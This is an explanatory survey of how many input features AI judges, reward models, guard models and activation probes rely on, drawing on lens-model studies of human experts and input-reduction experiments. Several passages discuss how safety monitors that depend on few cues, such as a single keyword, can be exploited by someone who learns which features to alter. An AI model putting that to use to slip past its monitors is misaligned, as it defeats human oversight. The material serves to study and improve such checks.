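# How Many Input Features AI Judges and Safety Classifiers Rely On

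## What it means for a judge or classifier to rely on a feature

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. Language models grade the answers of other language models, classifiers screen users' requests and chatbots' replies, and smaller classifiers check a network's internal activity for signs of misuse. Each checker reduces its input, often thousands of words, to a score, a choice between two answers, or a label such as "unsafe". It is usually unclear how much of the input affects that output. A checker that relies on one or two surface features may do well in testing and then fail when the inputs change, or when someone learns which features to alter.

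### Judges, reward models, guard models and probes

A judge is a language model that receives a text with instructions and returns a score, or receives two texts and returns the better one. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Petri, a current example, is an open-source toolbox for testing whether models deceive users or cooperate with harmful requests. One model acts out test scenarios with the model being tested, and a judge scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a run of 181 scenarios with each of two scenario-playing models, which produced 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges scored each transcript from 0 to 1 on every type of behaviour. Anthropic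 has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A reward model does similar work without written instructions. Developers take a language model and train it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, until it returns a single number for the quality of an answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two rewards r₁ and r₂ into the chance that answer 1 is the preferred one:

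P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73% chance. Developers use the rewards to train chatbots, filter data, and pick the best of several drafts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight such models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs.

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels a prompt, response or action as safe or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba that adds a middle label, "controversial", for content on which safety policies differ. Operators can use Qwen3Guard to stop a harmful reply while a chatbot is still producing it, and developers can use its labels as feedback in safety training.

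An activation probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's internal states instead of its text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the probe takes as input. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, adds up the products, and averages these sums over the whole prompt to produce a score. If the score passes a threshold, the operator can intervene. Probes add little cost because the language model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a full Gemini model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has put misuse probes into its Gemini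 models.

The output of any of these systems is its verdict. A judge, guard model or probe that watches another AI system is a monitor.

### Measures of performance

Suppose a guard model screens 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 120 prompts, and 80 of those are harmful. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 67%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%.

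F1 depends on how strictly the operator defines unsafe content. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version scores 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, strict mode scores higher, at 91.4 compared with 76.0. The Qwen Team's headline average uses the better mode for each benchmark, which is a little generous because an operator has to choose one beforehand.

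Recall at a fixed false-positive rate removes some of that freedom. The tester sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless inputs trigger an alarm, then reports the share of harmful inputs the system catches. This suits monitors with heavy traffic, where 1% of a million harmless requests is 10,000 false alarms. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive (here, a harmful input) above a random negative. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank harmless inputs above harmful ones. When verdicts are scores, researchers often report explained variance, which is the share of the spread in the scores that a simple model of the judge reproduces, from 0 to 1.

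Good results on such measures don't show how a system reaches its verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten current models 600 answers to hard exam questions, together with the correct answers, and asked whether each answer was right. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, but their leniency, the share of their mistakes in which they marked a wrong answer as right, differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. The judges averaged only about 21 mistakes each, so these shares are rough, and most of the reference labels came from the judges' own near-unanimous votes. Still, two equally accurate judges can err in opposite directions, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

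### Prediction, reliance and sufficiency

A cue is a feature of the input that could inform the verdict, such as the length of an answer, a keyword, a stated source, or the correctness of a calculation. Reliance on a cue is how much the verdict changes when only that cue changes. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right verdict in the training or test data but does not make that verdict right.

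Cues tend to occur together. Long answers are often careful, and sloppy answers often contain both typos and mistakes. This makes it easy to confuse three questions about a cue: whether it predicts the verdict, whether changing it changes the verdict, and whether it is enough to produce the verdict on its own.

Prediction is the easiest to study because it requires only past verdicts and a way to measure the cue. In *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) studied two systems that mark learners' spoken English, one from the audio and one from a transcript. Both systems' marks correlated with features that learners could exploit, and more strongly than expected from the human reference. Gao and colleagues infer over-reliance. Comparing with human marks is sensible because better speakers may really differ on those features. But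 noise in human marks weakens their correlations, so a more consistent marker could show higher correlations without any improper reliance.

Measuring a model's reliance on a cue requires changing the cue. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines a reward model's response to an attribute as the expected change in reward when the attribute goes from absent to present and the rest of the text stays the same. To estimate this, it uses a language model to rewrite each text with the attribute flipped. But the rewrites also change other things. For example, GPT-4o, the model used in the paper, corrects typos even when not instructed to. *RATE* therefore uses a second rewrite to flip the attribute back, then compares the two rewritten versions, which share these side effects.

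Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite on a case where the answer was known in advance, by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A plain comparison of average rewards showed an apparent penalty for opening vowels that grew as they added typos, while the double rewrite gave an effect near zero throughout. On several leading reward models, the plain comparison also gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Their correction requires that the side effects of rewriting not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward separately from the attribute under study.

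A cue can also have a large effect on a label even though its presence doesn't help predict that label. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) describes a miniature language of food reviews in which half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation. "Delicious" therefore appears as often in bad reviews ("wasn't delicious") as in good ones. Its presence doesn't predict the sentiment, but replacing it with "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein's example concerns true labels, but the same holds for the verdicts of any judge that handles negation correctly.

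Some methods use prediction to choose which features to test with edits. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, starts with examples that contain a cue but whose correct label differs from the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier gives the cue's usual label to these examples more often than to examples without the cue, *UNMASK* then tests the cue by editing texts.

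A feature is sufficient for a verdict if its presence alone is enough to produce it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions that image classifiers may label a lush hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep, in which case the background is sufficient. Suppose a guard model flags any text containing either of two keywords. If a text contains both, deleting only one leaves the flag in place, so a test that alters one cue at a time would find no reliance on either, although each is sufficient. If the guard instead requires both keywords, deleting either one removes the flag, so each is necessary but not sufficient. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses probabilities of causation to distinguish necessary from sufficient features for text classifiers. Other researchers have written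 algorithms that search for the smallest part of an input that preserves the verdict.

### A worked example

Let a judge's score be S = 0.5 × L + 0.5 × C, where L is the length of an answer and C is its correctness, both scaled to have variance 1. Both coefficients, 0.5 here, are called cue weights. Psychologists fit equations like this to human experts' decisions in what they call the lens model. The correlation between length and correctness in the answers the judge receives is ρ.

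The variance of the score is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × ρ = (1 + ρ)/2. The covariance of the score with length is 0.5 + 0.5ρ, which is also (1 + ρ)/2. The share of the variance that length alone explains is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Since length has variance 1, this share is also (1 + ρ)/2. For the same judge, length therefore explains 90% of the variance if the correlation ρ is 0.8 and 50% if there is no correlation.

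| Judge | Correlation of length and correctness | Variance explained by length alone | Change in score when length rises by 1 and correctness stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × L + 0.5 × C | 0.8 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 × L + 0.5 × C | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 × L + 0.5 × C | −0.8 | 10% | 0.5 |
| C only | 0.8 | 64% | 0 |

In the bottom row, the judge ignores length completely, but length still predicts its scores rather well. An analyst who measured both length and correctness could recover the true weights by fitting both cues together, but the estimates become less precise as the cues become more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, each estimated weight has 2.8 times the variance it would have with uncorrelated cues, given the same noise and amount of data. An analyst who measured only length could not recover the true weights from any amount of data.

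In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a real version of this example on five reward models. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). They checked how often each model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one. Length affected the results for all five. The oldest model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised the wordy version and could rank a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. A language model produced the wordy versions in a single rewrite, so by the reasoning of Reber and colleagues, some of the gap may come from changes other than length.

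### Counting cues

Given a weight for every cue, how many cues does a judge use? Counting the weights that differ from zero works badly, because weights fitted to real data are almost never exactly zero. Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, proposes a softer count for a similar problem in signal processing:

effective number = (sum of |w|)² / (sum of w²)

The effective number lies between 1 and the number of cues, and equals the plain count only when all the non-zero weights are the same size. If a judge has a weight of 0.9 on one cue and 0.01 on each of ten others, the plain count is 11. The weights add up to 1 and their squares to 0.811, so the effective number is 1/0.811, or about 1.2. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the effective number, but changing the units of one cue does, so the cues need to be on a common scale first.

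Another formula, from *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), treats the weights as shares of a total and raises 2 to the power of their entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. For the same eleven weights, it gives 1.7. Both formulas belong to a family of measures that differ in how heavily they discount small weights. Ecologists use related measures, called Hill numbers, for species diversity.

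Any such count depends on which features the analyst lists. The judge in the worked example has an effective number of 2. If an analyst replaces length with two nearly identical measures, word count and character count, and the fit splits the weight evenly between them, the number rises to 2.7 although the judge has not changed. Eisenstein points out that even the basic units are a choice, since the features could be bytes, words or whole phrases.

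How many features a judge relies on also depends on the set of inputs and the error the analyst will tolerate. Among answers of equal length, length explains none of the variation in scores, whatever its weight. More complicated systems may also behave differently on different kinds of input; Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalize to long ones. With a correlation of 0.8, length alone reproduces the worked example's scores if the analyst accepts 10% unexplained variance, but at 5% the analyst needs correctness too. A statement like "this judge uses three cues" means little unless the analyst specifies all of this.

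### When few cues are a fault

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the objects could appear elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. A person would use shape and classify both sets correctly. Location and shape are each a single cue, so the shortcut and the intended rule can be distinguished only by testing on the new arrangement, not by counting cues.

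The same thing happens outside toy cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

But sometimes one cue is enough to settle the question. If the task is to say whether a sum is right, only correctness should matter, and a judge that also weighed length and tone would use more of the input but judge worse. A model's weights don't show whether a cue should decide the answer. Eisenstein argues that a spurious cue can't be usefully defined without knowledge of the task. The Qwen Team applied such knowledge in the training data for Qwen3Guard, pairing unsafe prompts such as "How to make a bomb" with safe ones of the same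 form, such as "How to make a cake", so that the model would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. But a guard that relied on the word "bomb" would get both prompts right and could still flag a question about the history of bomb disposal.

Reliance on few cues also matters to people who want a particular verdict. Gao and colleagues worry that learners could raise their marks by exploiting a shortcut without improving their English. If the mark depended only on how well learners speak, they could raise it only by speaking better, so the remedy is not necessarily to use more cues.

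## How many cues human experts use

Since the 1950s, psychologists have fitted cue weights to the decisions of clinicians, stockbrokers and magistrates, as can be done for a language model. They found that a weighted sum of a few cues reproduces most of what can be predicted about an expert's decisions. This doesn't show by itself that experts use only a few cues.

### The lens model

Someone who forecasts the weather or diagnoses an illness has to infer a state they can't observe. In the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe perception, this hidden state produces observable but fallible cues. The person weights the cues and combines them into a judgment, which is accurate to the extent that the weights match the cues' real relations to the hidden state.

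*Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes an early study by Kenneth Hammond, who first applied the model to clinical judgment. In the 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

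Policy capturing looks only at the expert's side of the lens. The expert judges a few dozen cases or more, the researcher records the value of every cue in each case, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments:

judgment = b₁ × cue₁ + b₂ × cue₂ + … + bₖ × cueₖ + error

The method doesn't require right answers, so it also works for matters of taste. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reports that researchers had captured the policies of loan officers, auditors, literary critics and trout hatchery employees, and had predicted the votes of US senators. Researchers have since applied the method to language models.

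When the true state is known, the researcher can fit a second regression to it, using the same cues. The lens model equation then splits the expert's accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

- rₐ is accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the true values.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if the expert weights the cues in the right proportions.
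- Rₑ is the predictability of the world, the correlation between the true values and the regression fitted to them.
- Rₛ is consistency, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the regression fitted to them.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It is positive if the expert makes good use of something the regressions miss, such as an unlisted cue or a combination of cues.

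An expert with G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.8, Rₛ = 0.7 and C = 0 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, although the expert's weights are nearly right. Much of the loss comes from inconsistency. Replacing the expert with a regression fitted to the expert's own judgments would raise Rₛ to 1 and accuracy to 0.72. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. If C were 0.2 instead, the second term would add 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.71 and the expert's accuracy would reach 0.59, which is still worse than the regression. The expert would need a C of more than 0.5 to beat it.

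### How few cues reproduce the judgments

The best-known summary is *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971). In the policy-capturing studies it reviews, three cues usually accounted for more than 80% of the predictable variance in a person's judgments (the part that a regression on all the cues can explain), and the most important cue alone accounted for more than 40%.

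The same studies often asked people how much weight they gave each cue, for instance by having them divide 100 points among the cues. People overstated the weight of minor cues and understated how much they relied on the major ones. Psychologists disagreed about how much to trust such reports. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded from six experiments that people are unaware of what affects their judgments. Slovic and colleagues describe these experiments but suggest that the criticism may be overstated, because other researchers had checked what people said while making choices against independent data and found that the data supported it.

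More cues can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In an unpublished experiment from 1973, Paul Slovic asked eight experienced horse-race handicappers which of 88 variables they would want. They then predicted the results of past races using their preferred 5, 10, 20 or 40 variables. As the number of variables rose, their accuracy stayed about the same on average, while their confidence kept growing.

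*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models of bail decisions in two English courts. One followed the ideal of due process and took a weighted sum of all 25 recorded cues. The other, the matching heuristic, checks a short list of cues in order and predicts a punitive decision, such as custody, at the first cue that points that way. If none does, it predicts unconditional bail. The heuristic used no more than about three cues, yet predicted the decisions better in both courts. The cues it used were earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Dhami called this "passing the buck", and found that those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

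Court records can't show whether the magistrates relied on these cues, because prosecutors and magistrates may both have responded to something unrecorded. In the thesis *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami partly addresses this problem by also giving individual magistrates hypothetical cases, where the researcher controls what they see. The matching heuristic again predicted best, but its advantage may not hold in other courts. In *On the Complexity of Traffic Judges' Decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) ran a similar comparison on 639 traffic-court files, letting each model select its own number of variables, and did not reproduce that advantage.

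### How consistent experts are

In another Swedish-led line of work, Berndt Brehmer studied why the regressions fit as well as they do, and why they don't fit better. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025), he concluded that linear models fit human judgments well and that combinations of cues usually add little. He also concluded that people are inconsistent, more so in some tasks than others, and that even people with long experience of the same task weight the cues very differently. Brehmer traced some of the inconsistency to how people learn. When the cues don't predict the outcome perfectly, people keep looking for a rule that would explain every case. No such rule exists, so they keep changing rules and eventually return to ones they had dropped.

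*Determinants of Linear Judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines lens model statistics from five decades of studies. It covers 259 tasks from 78 papers, with an average of 19 people per task and 88 judgments per person. The version published in 2008 has a slightly different sample of 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the 2007 version, average accuracy was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79, while C averaged only 0.05. Bootstrapping, which replaces people's judgments with the predictions of a regression fitted to them, would have achieved an average accuracy of 0.64, so it would generally have done better than the people themselves.

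A consistency of 0.80 means that the regression explains roughly 64% of the variance in a typical person's judgments. If three cues account for 80% of that, they explain about half of the total variance. Some of the other half is noise, and some may be cue use that the regression can't represent. The low average C suggests that anything people do beyond what the regression captures rarely makes them much more accurate.

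Matching seems to be harder when there are many cues. It averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in the rest. Experts had a lower average than novices (0.68 compared with 0.83), but their tasks were also less predictable and had a larger C. After adjusting for both, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices, but found no effect of expertise on accuracy or matching. These averages probably understate how well people do because they ignore measurement error, a defect that *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises in the earlier reviews.

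### Why a good fit doesn't count the cues

Suppose an expert gives equal weight to ten cues, and every pair of cues has a correlation of 0.5. A regression on any one cue then explains 55% of the variance in the expert's judgments, and a regression on any three explains 82%. These results would resemble Slovic and Lichtenstein's finding, even though the expert uses all ten cues. Three cues explain this much because they are correlated with the other seven. If the cues were uncorrelated, three would explain only 30%.

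The finding that three cues suffice is informative mainly when the researcher made the cues independent, and cues are rarely independent in natural settings. Every field study in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection had correlated cues. In about half of those studies the correlations were high, usually meaning an average of at least 0.4.

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan raised a related problem in 1974. A linear model will fit well even with poor weights if each cue tends to push the judgment in one direction and the measurements contain some error. In one of Dawes's examples, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. An equally weighted sum of three standardised cues had a correlation of 0.48. It also predicted new cases better than a regression with fitted weights.

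The effective number of cues shows how little the weights can matter. For uncorrelated cues with positive weights, the squared correlation between the weighted sum and the plain sum equals the effective number divided by the actual number. If an expert gives four such cues weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the effective number is 3.3 and the correlation between the two sums is 0.91. If each pair of cues has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.98. An analyst who treated the weights as equal would therefore still closely reproduce the expert's judgments. Slovic and colleagues accordingly warn that the linearity researchers see in judgments may be a property of linear models and not of people.

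Some experts combine cues in ways that a sum can't express. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked two stockbrokers to rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors, using a design that could detect whether the effect of one factor depended on another. Both brokers' ratings showed substantial dependence of this kind. Two brokers are a small sample, but their ratings show that combinations of cues don't always play the small role found in other studies.

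Gerd Gigerenzer asked how many cues a good judge needs. With Daniel Goldstein, he proposed a rule called take-the-best for choosing, say, the larger of two cities. It checks cues in order of how often they point to the right answer, and decides on the first cue that distinguishes the two cities. In a 1999 comparison on 20 prediction problems, take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues, while regression used all the available cues, an average of 7.7. Regression was more accurate on the data it was fitted to (77% correct against 75%), but take-the-best was more accurate on new data (71% against 68%). Regression has to estimate many weights from few cases, so some of what it learns is noise.

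A rule that uses few cues can perform as well as one that uses them all, but this also makes it hard to detect. Consider four yes-or-no cues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so the first cue on which two options differ decides between them. A person who adds up all four cues will therefore always make the same choice as a person who stops at the first difference, and no number of past verdicts can show which method either person used.

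To learn how many cues people used, researchers had to observe how they searched for information. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people took information from envelopes on a board, or in which a device tracked their eye movements. People often started by eliminating options on a single attribute, then weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the few that were left. They were more likely to use simpler rules when they were short of time, when data were missing or when there were many options.

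Karelaia and Hogarth's data provide some evidence against one-cue rules as a general account of human judgment. If people naturally relied on the best cue, they should do well in tasks where one cue outweighs all the others. They did worst in those tasks, with an average accuracy of 0.51 when each cue's weight exceeded the sum of the smaller ones, compared with 0.66 when the weights were equal.

### Which cues experts use

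Shanteau (1992), in *How Much Information Does an Expert Use?*, disputed the assumption that experts should use more information than novices. Novices also use several cues, but according to Shanteau they lack the ability to distinguish relevant cues from irrelevant ones, so the number of cues is a poor measure of expertise.

Policy capturing is badly suited to testing this, because the researcher usually chooses the cues and gives participants a list, so participants don't use the skill that Shanteau considers essential. Karelaia and Hogarth's data offer weak evidence that this skill matters. In tasks with more than three cues, accuracy averaged 0.62 when people had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.46 when they were given the cues. The tasks differed, though, and people who look for their own cues may find useful ones that the researcher left out.

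Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in Experts*, points out that decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics. This is partly why the two groups reached different conclusions about experts. Findings about clinicians may therefore be a poor guide to a human or AI judge that checks proofs.

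### People and language models on the same cases

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, gave the same written cases to people and to five language models. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, and Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash, whose versions varied between scenarios. Each case described a person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and gave a gender, an age (20, 40 or 60) and a religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which makes 144 combinations. In the five scenarios, the model had to rate its trust in a senior manager, or set the size of a loan, the size of a donation, the length of a trip with a guide, or the hours to leave a child with a babysitter.

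Each model judged every combination 12 times, for 43,200 runs in all. After each decision, it rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity in a questionnaire. About 1,000 people recruited online answered the same questions, each about a single case. Lerman and Dover then regressed the decisions on the three ratings and the demographic details.

| Scenario | Variance explained, five models | Variance explained, people |
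|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | 0.68–0.82 | 0.62 |
| Loan | 0.23–0.64 | 0.04 |
| Donation | 0.06–0.26 | 0.00 |
| Trip guide | 0.26–0.53 | 0.24 |
| Babysitter | 0.56–0.84 | 0.21 |

The regression fits every model better than it fits people, in every scenario. Lerman and Dover take this to mean that the models behave more like fixed functions of the text, whereas human judgment is more variable and sensitive to context. They may be right, but the design exaggerates the difference, because each model answered 1,728 times per scenario, while the human figures pool about 200 people who answered once each. Even if every person followed a perfectly consistent rule, some could be more generous than others. If those differences had three times the variance that the cues produce, the pooled regression would explain only 25% of the variance in answers. Lens model studies avoid this problem by fitting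 each person separately, and their average consistency of 0.80 corresponds to about 64% of the variance.

The table fits this explanation. People came closest to the models in the manager scenario, where they answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and were furthest from them in scenarios such as loans, where they could name any amount. People may also have come closer in the manager scenario because the decision and the ratings came from similar questionnaires, which would raise the fit for everybody. More generally, the ratings came from the same conversation as the decision, so a model could adjust its ratings to suit what it had just decided. Lerman and Dover acknowledge this problem and the mismatch between repeated runs and single answers.

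All three traits in the manager scenario have the same scale, so their regression coefficients can be used to make a rough count of cues. The effective number of traits is 1.9 for people and between 2.5 and 3.0 for the models. People put most of their weight on integrity, some on competence and almost none on benevolence, while all five models gave benevolence a clear positive weight.

But people's ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.13 to 0.57 for the models. Lerman and Dover call this a halo effect, in which people who thought the manager honest also tended to think the manager kind. When the ratings are this closely correlated, a sample of 200 is too small to show precisely how much weight people give each trait, so the human count of 1.9 is uncertain.

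The models also used cues other than the three traits. In the loan scenario, raising the applicant's age from 20 to 60 increased the suggested loan by about $10,800 to $34,700, depending on the model. In all five models, this was a larger effect than that of an extra point of competence. Four of the five also favoured Jewish over Christian applicants by a statistically significant amount, and all five favoured men over women. In the babysitter scenario, age, religion and gender made little difference.

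None of the demographic effects on loans was statistically significant for people, and Lerman and Dover conclude that the models are more biased. But the human sample is too small to support much of a comparison. People suggested loans about $4,300 smaller for men than for women, an effect nearly as large as GPT-5's $5,400 in the opposite direction, but with about 200 answers it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

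## Classifiers that keep their answer when most of the input is removed

Past verdicts alone often can't show how many cues a judge used. With a classifier, researchers can remove part of the input, run the classifier again, and continue until the verdict changes. In experiments from 2018 onwards, classifiers often kept their verdict with only one or two words of a question, or a twentieth of the pixels in an image. A classifier that needs only one word to reach its verdict may still use many when it has the full input.

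### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a procedure called input reduction. It measures the importance of a word by the drop in the model's confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its original answer, when the word is missing:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here x is the input, y is the original answer and f is the model's probability for that answer. The procedure has three steps:

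1. Compute the importance of every remaining word.
2. Remove the least important word.
3. If the answer stays the same, return to step 1. If it changes, put the last word back and stop.

Calculating each word's exact importance requires a separate run of the model, so Feng and colleagues used the model's gradient to approximate the importance of all the words at once. They also explored up to five candidate deletions at each step to find shorter remnants.

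Feng and colleagues tested models on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). In VQA, it answers a question about a photograph. The researchers shortened only the question or the hypothesis, leaving an average of 2.3 words in SQuAD, 1.5 in SNLI and 2.3 in VQA. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

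Crowd workers then attempted the same tasks with either the original or the shortened text. The model had answered every original correctly, and by design it gave the same answers to the shortened versions.

| Task | People, original text | People, remnant |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
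| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because the models were trained to give confident answers to complete sentences but never to be unsure about fragments. When the researchers fine-tuned the SQuAD model to be uncertain about its remnants, the average remnant grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. People's scores on the new remnants rose to 51.6.

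Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) cast doubt on this explanation in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*. They repeated the test with BERT and XLNet, two language models whose extensive pretraining should have made their confidence more reliable. The remnants were just as short, averaging between 1.1 and 2.7 words on six datasets. Training BERT to be uncertain about remnants did not make it more robust either. Its scores on datasets from other sources fell by 2.7 points on average, although the effect varied widely. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the remnants may contain useful signals that people don't recognise.

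The most common SQuAD remnant was an empty question, which occurred in 40% of cases. The researchers shortened only the question, so the model still had the whole passage, and some passages have an obvious candidate for an answer. A two-word remnant therefore shows how many words of the question the model needed, not how many words of the whole input determined its answer.

### Sufficient input subsets

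Input reduction finds one remnant, but an input may contain several separate pieces of evidence, each enough for the verdict. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, wrote an algorithm to find them. A sufficient input subset is a set of features, such as words or pixels, that keeps the classifier's score at or above a threshold τ when all other features are masked, and that contains no smaller set that does the same. To mask a feature, the algorithm replaces it with its average value in the data. It then works as follows:

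1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the score least. Repeat with the remaining features until none is left, and record the order.
2. Start from the fully masked input and restore features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the score reaches τ. The restored features form the first subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat steps 1 and 2 with the other features. Stop when the remaining features together score below τ.

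Input reduction stops at the first deletion that changes the answer, but this search continues until no features are left. A score can fall below the threshold and rise above it again as more features are removed, so stopping at the first failure may miss a smaller subset. The longer search takes many runs of the classifier, and for a text of 100 words, step 1 alone takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from a subset the search finds drops the score below the threshold. But the search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a deletion, so it may miss an even smaller subset elsewhere in the input.

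They applied the algorithm to a network that predicts ratings of a beer's aroma from written reviews. One favourable review contained three separate subsets of its text, each enough for a positive prediction. In other reviews, the sentences that a human annotator had marked as describing the aroma often weren't enough to preserve the network's prediction, so the network was relying on other parts of the text.

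### Image classifiers with 5% of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the same search to CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of 1,024 pixels each, in ten classes such as ships and birds. They kept the 5% of pixels that the search masked last, about 51 per image, and blanked the rest.

ResNet18, a standard network, classified 95.2% of the test images correctly when given the full images and 94.8% when given only a selected 5% of each image's pixels. It was slightly more confident on the reduced images. Two other networks gave similar results. When the 5% was chosen at random, all three networks did no better than guessing. Four people shown 100 of the images with selected pixels classified 19.2% correctly, compared with about 94% for people shown full images.

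Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where people see nothing relevant. They also found it in larger photographs. A network trained on ImageNet needed on average 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence, and many of those pixels lay near the border. In a picture of a pizza, most of them were on the edge of the plate and the table.

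Combining several networks into one classifier increased the number of pixels needed, probably because the networks relied on different patterns. One ResNet18 had an accuracy of only 25.8% when it was given just the pixels kept for another ResNet18, which had been trained the same way from a different random start.

### What attribution methods estimate

Searching for small subsets takes many runs, so researchers more often use attribution methods, which score each token's contribution to the verdict. These methods estimate different quantities.

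Masking one token at a time measures how much the verdict changes when only that token is removed. This is close to the definition of reliance, except that the cue is always a single token and the only change tested is its removal.

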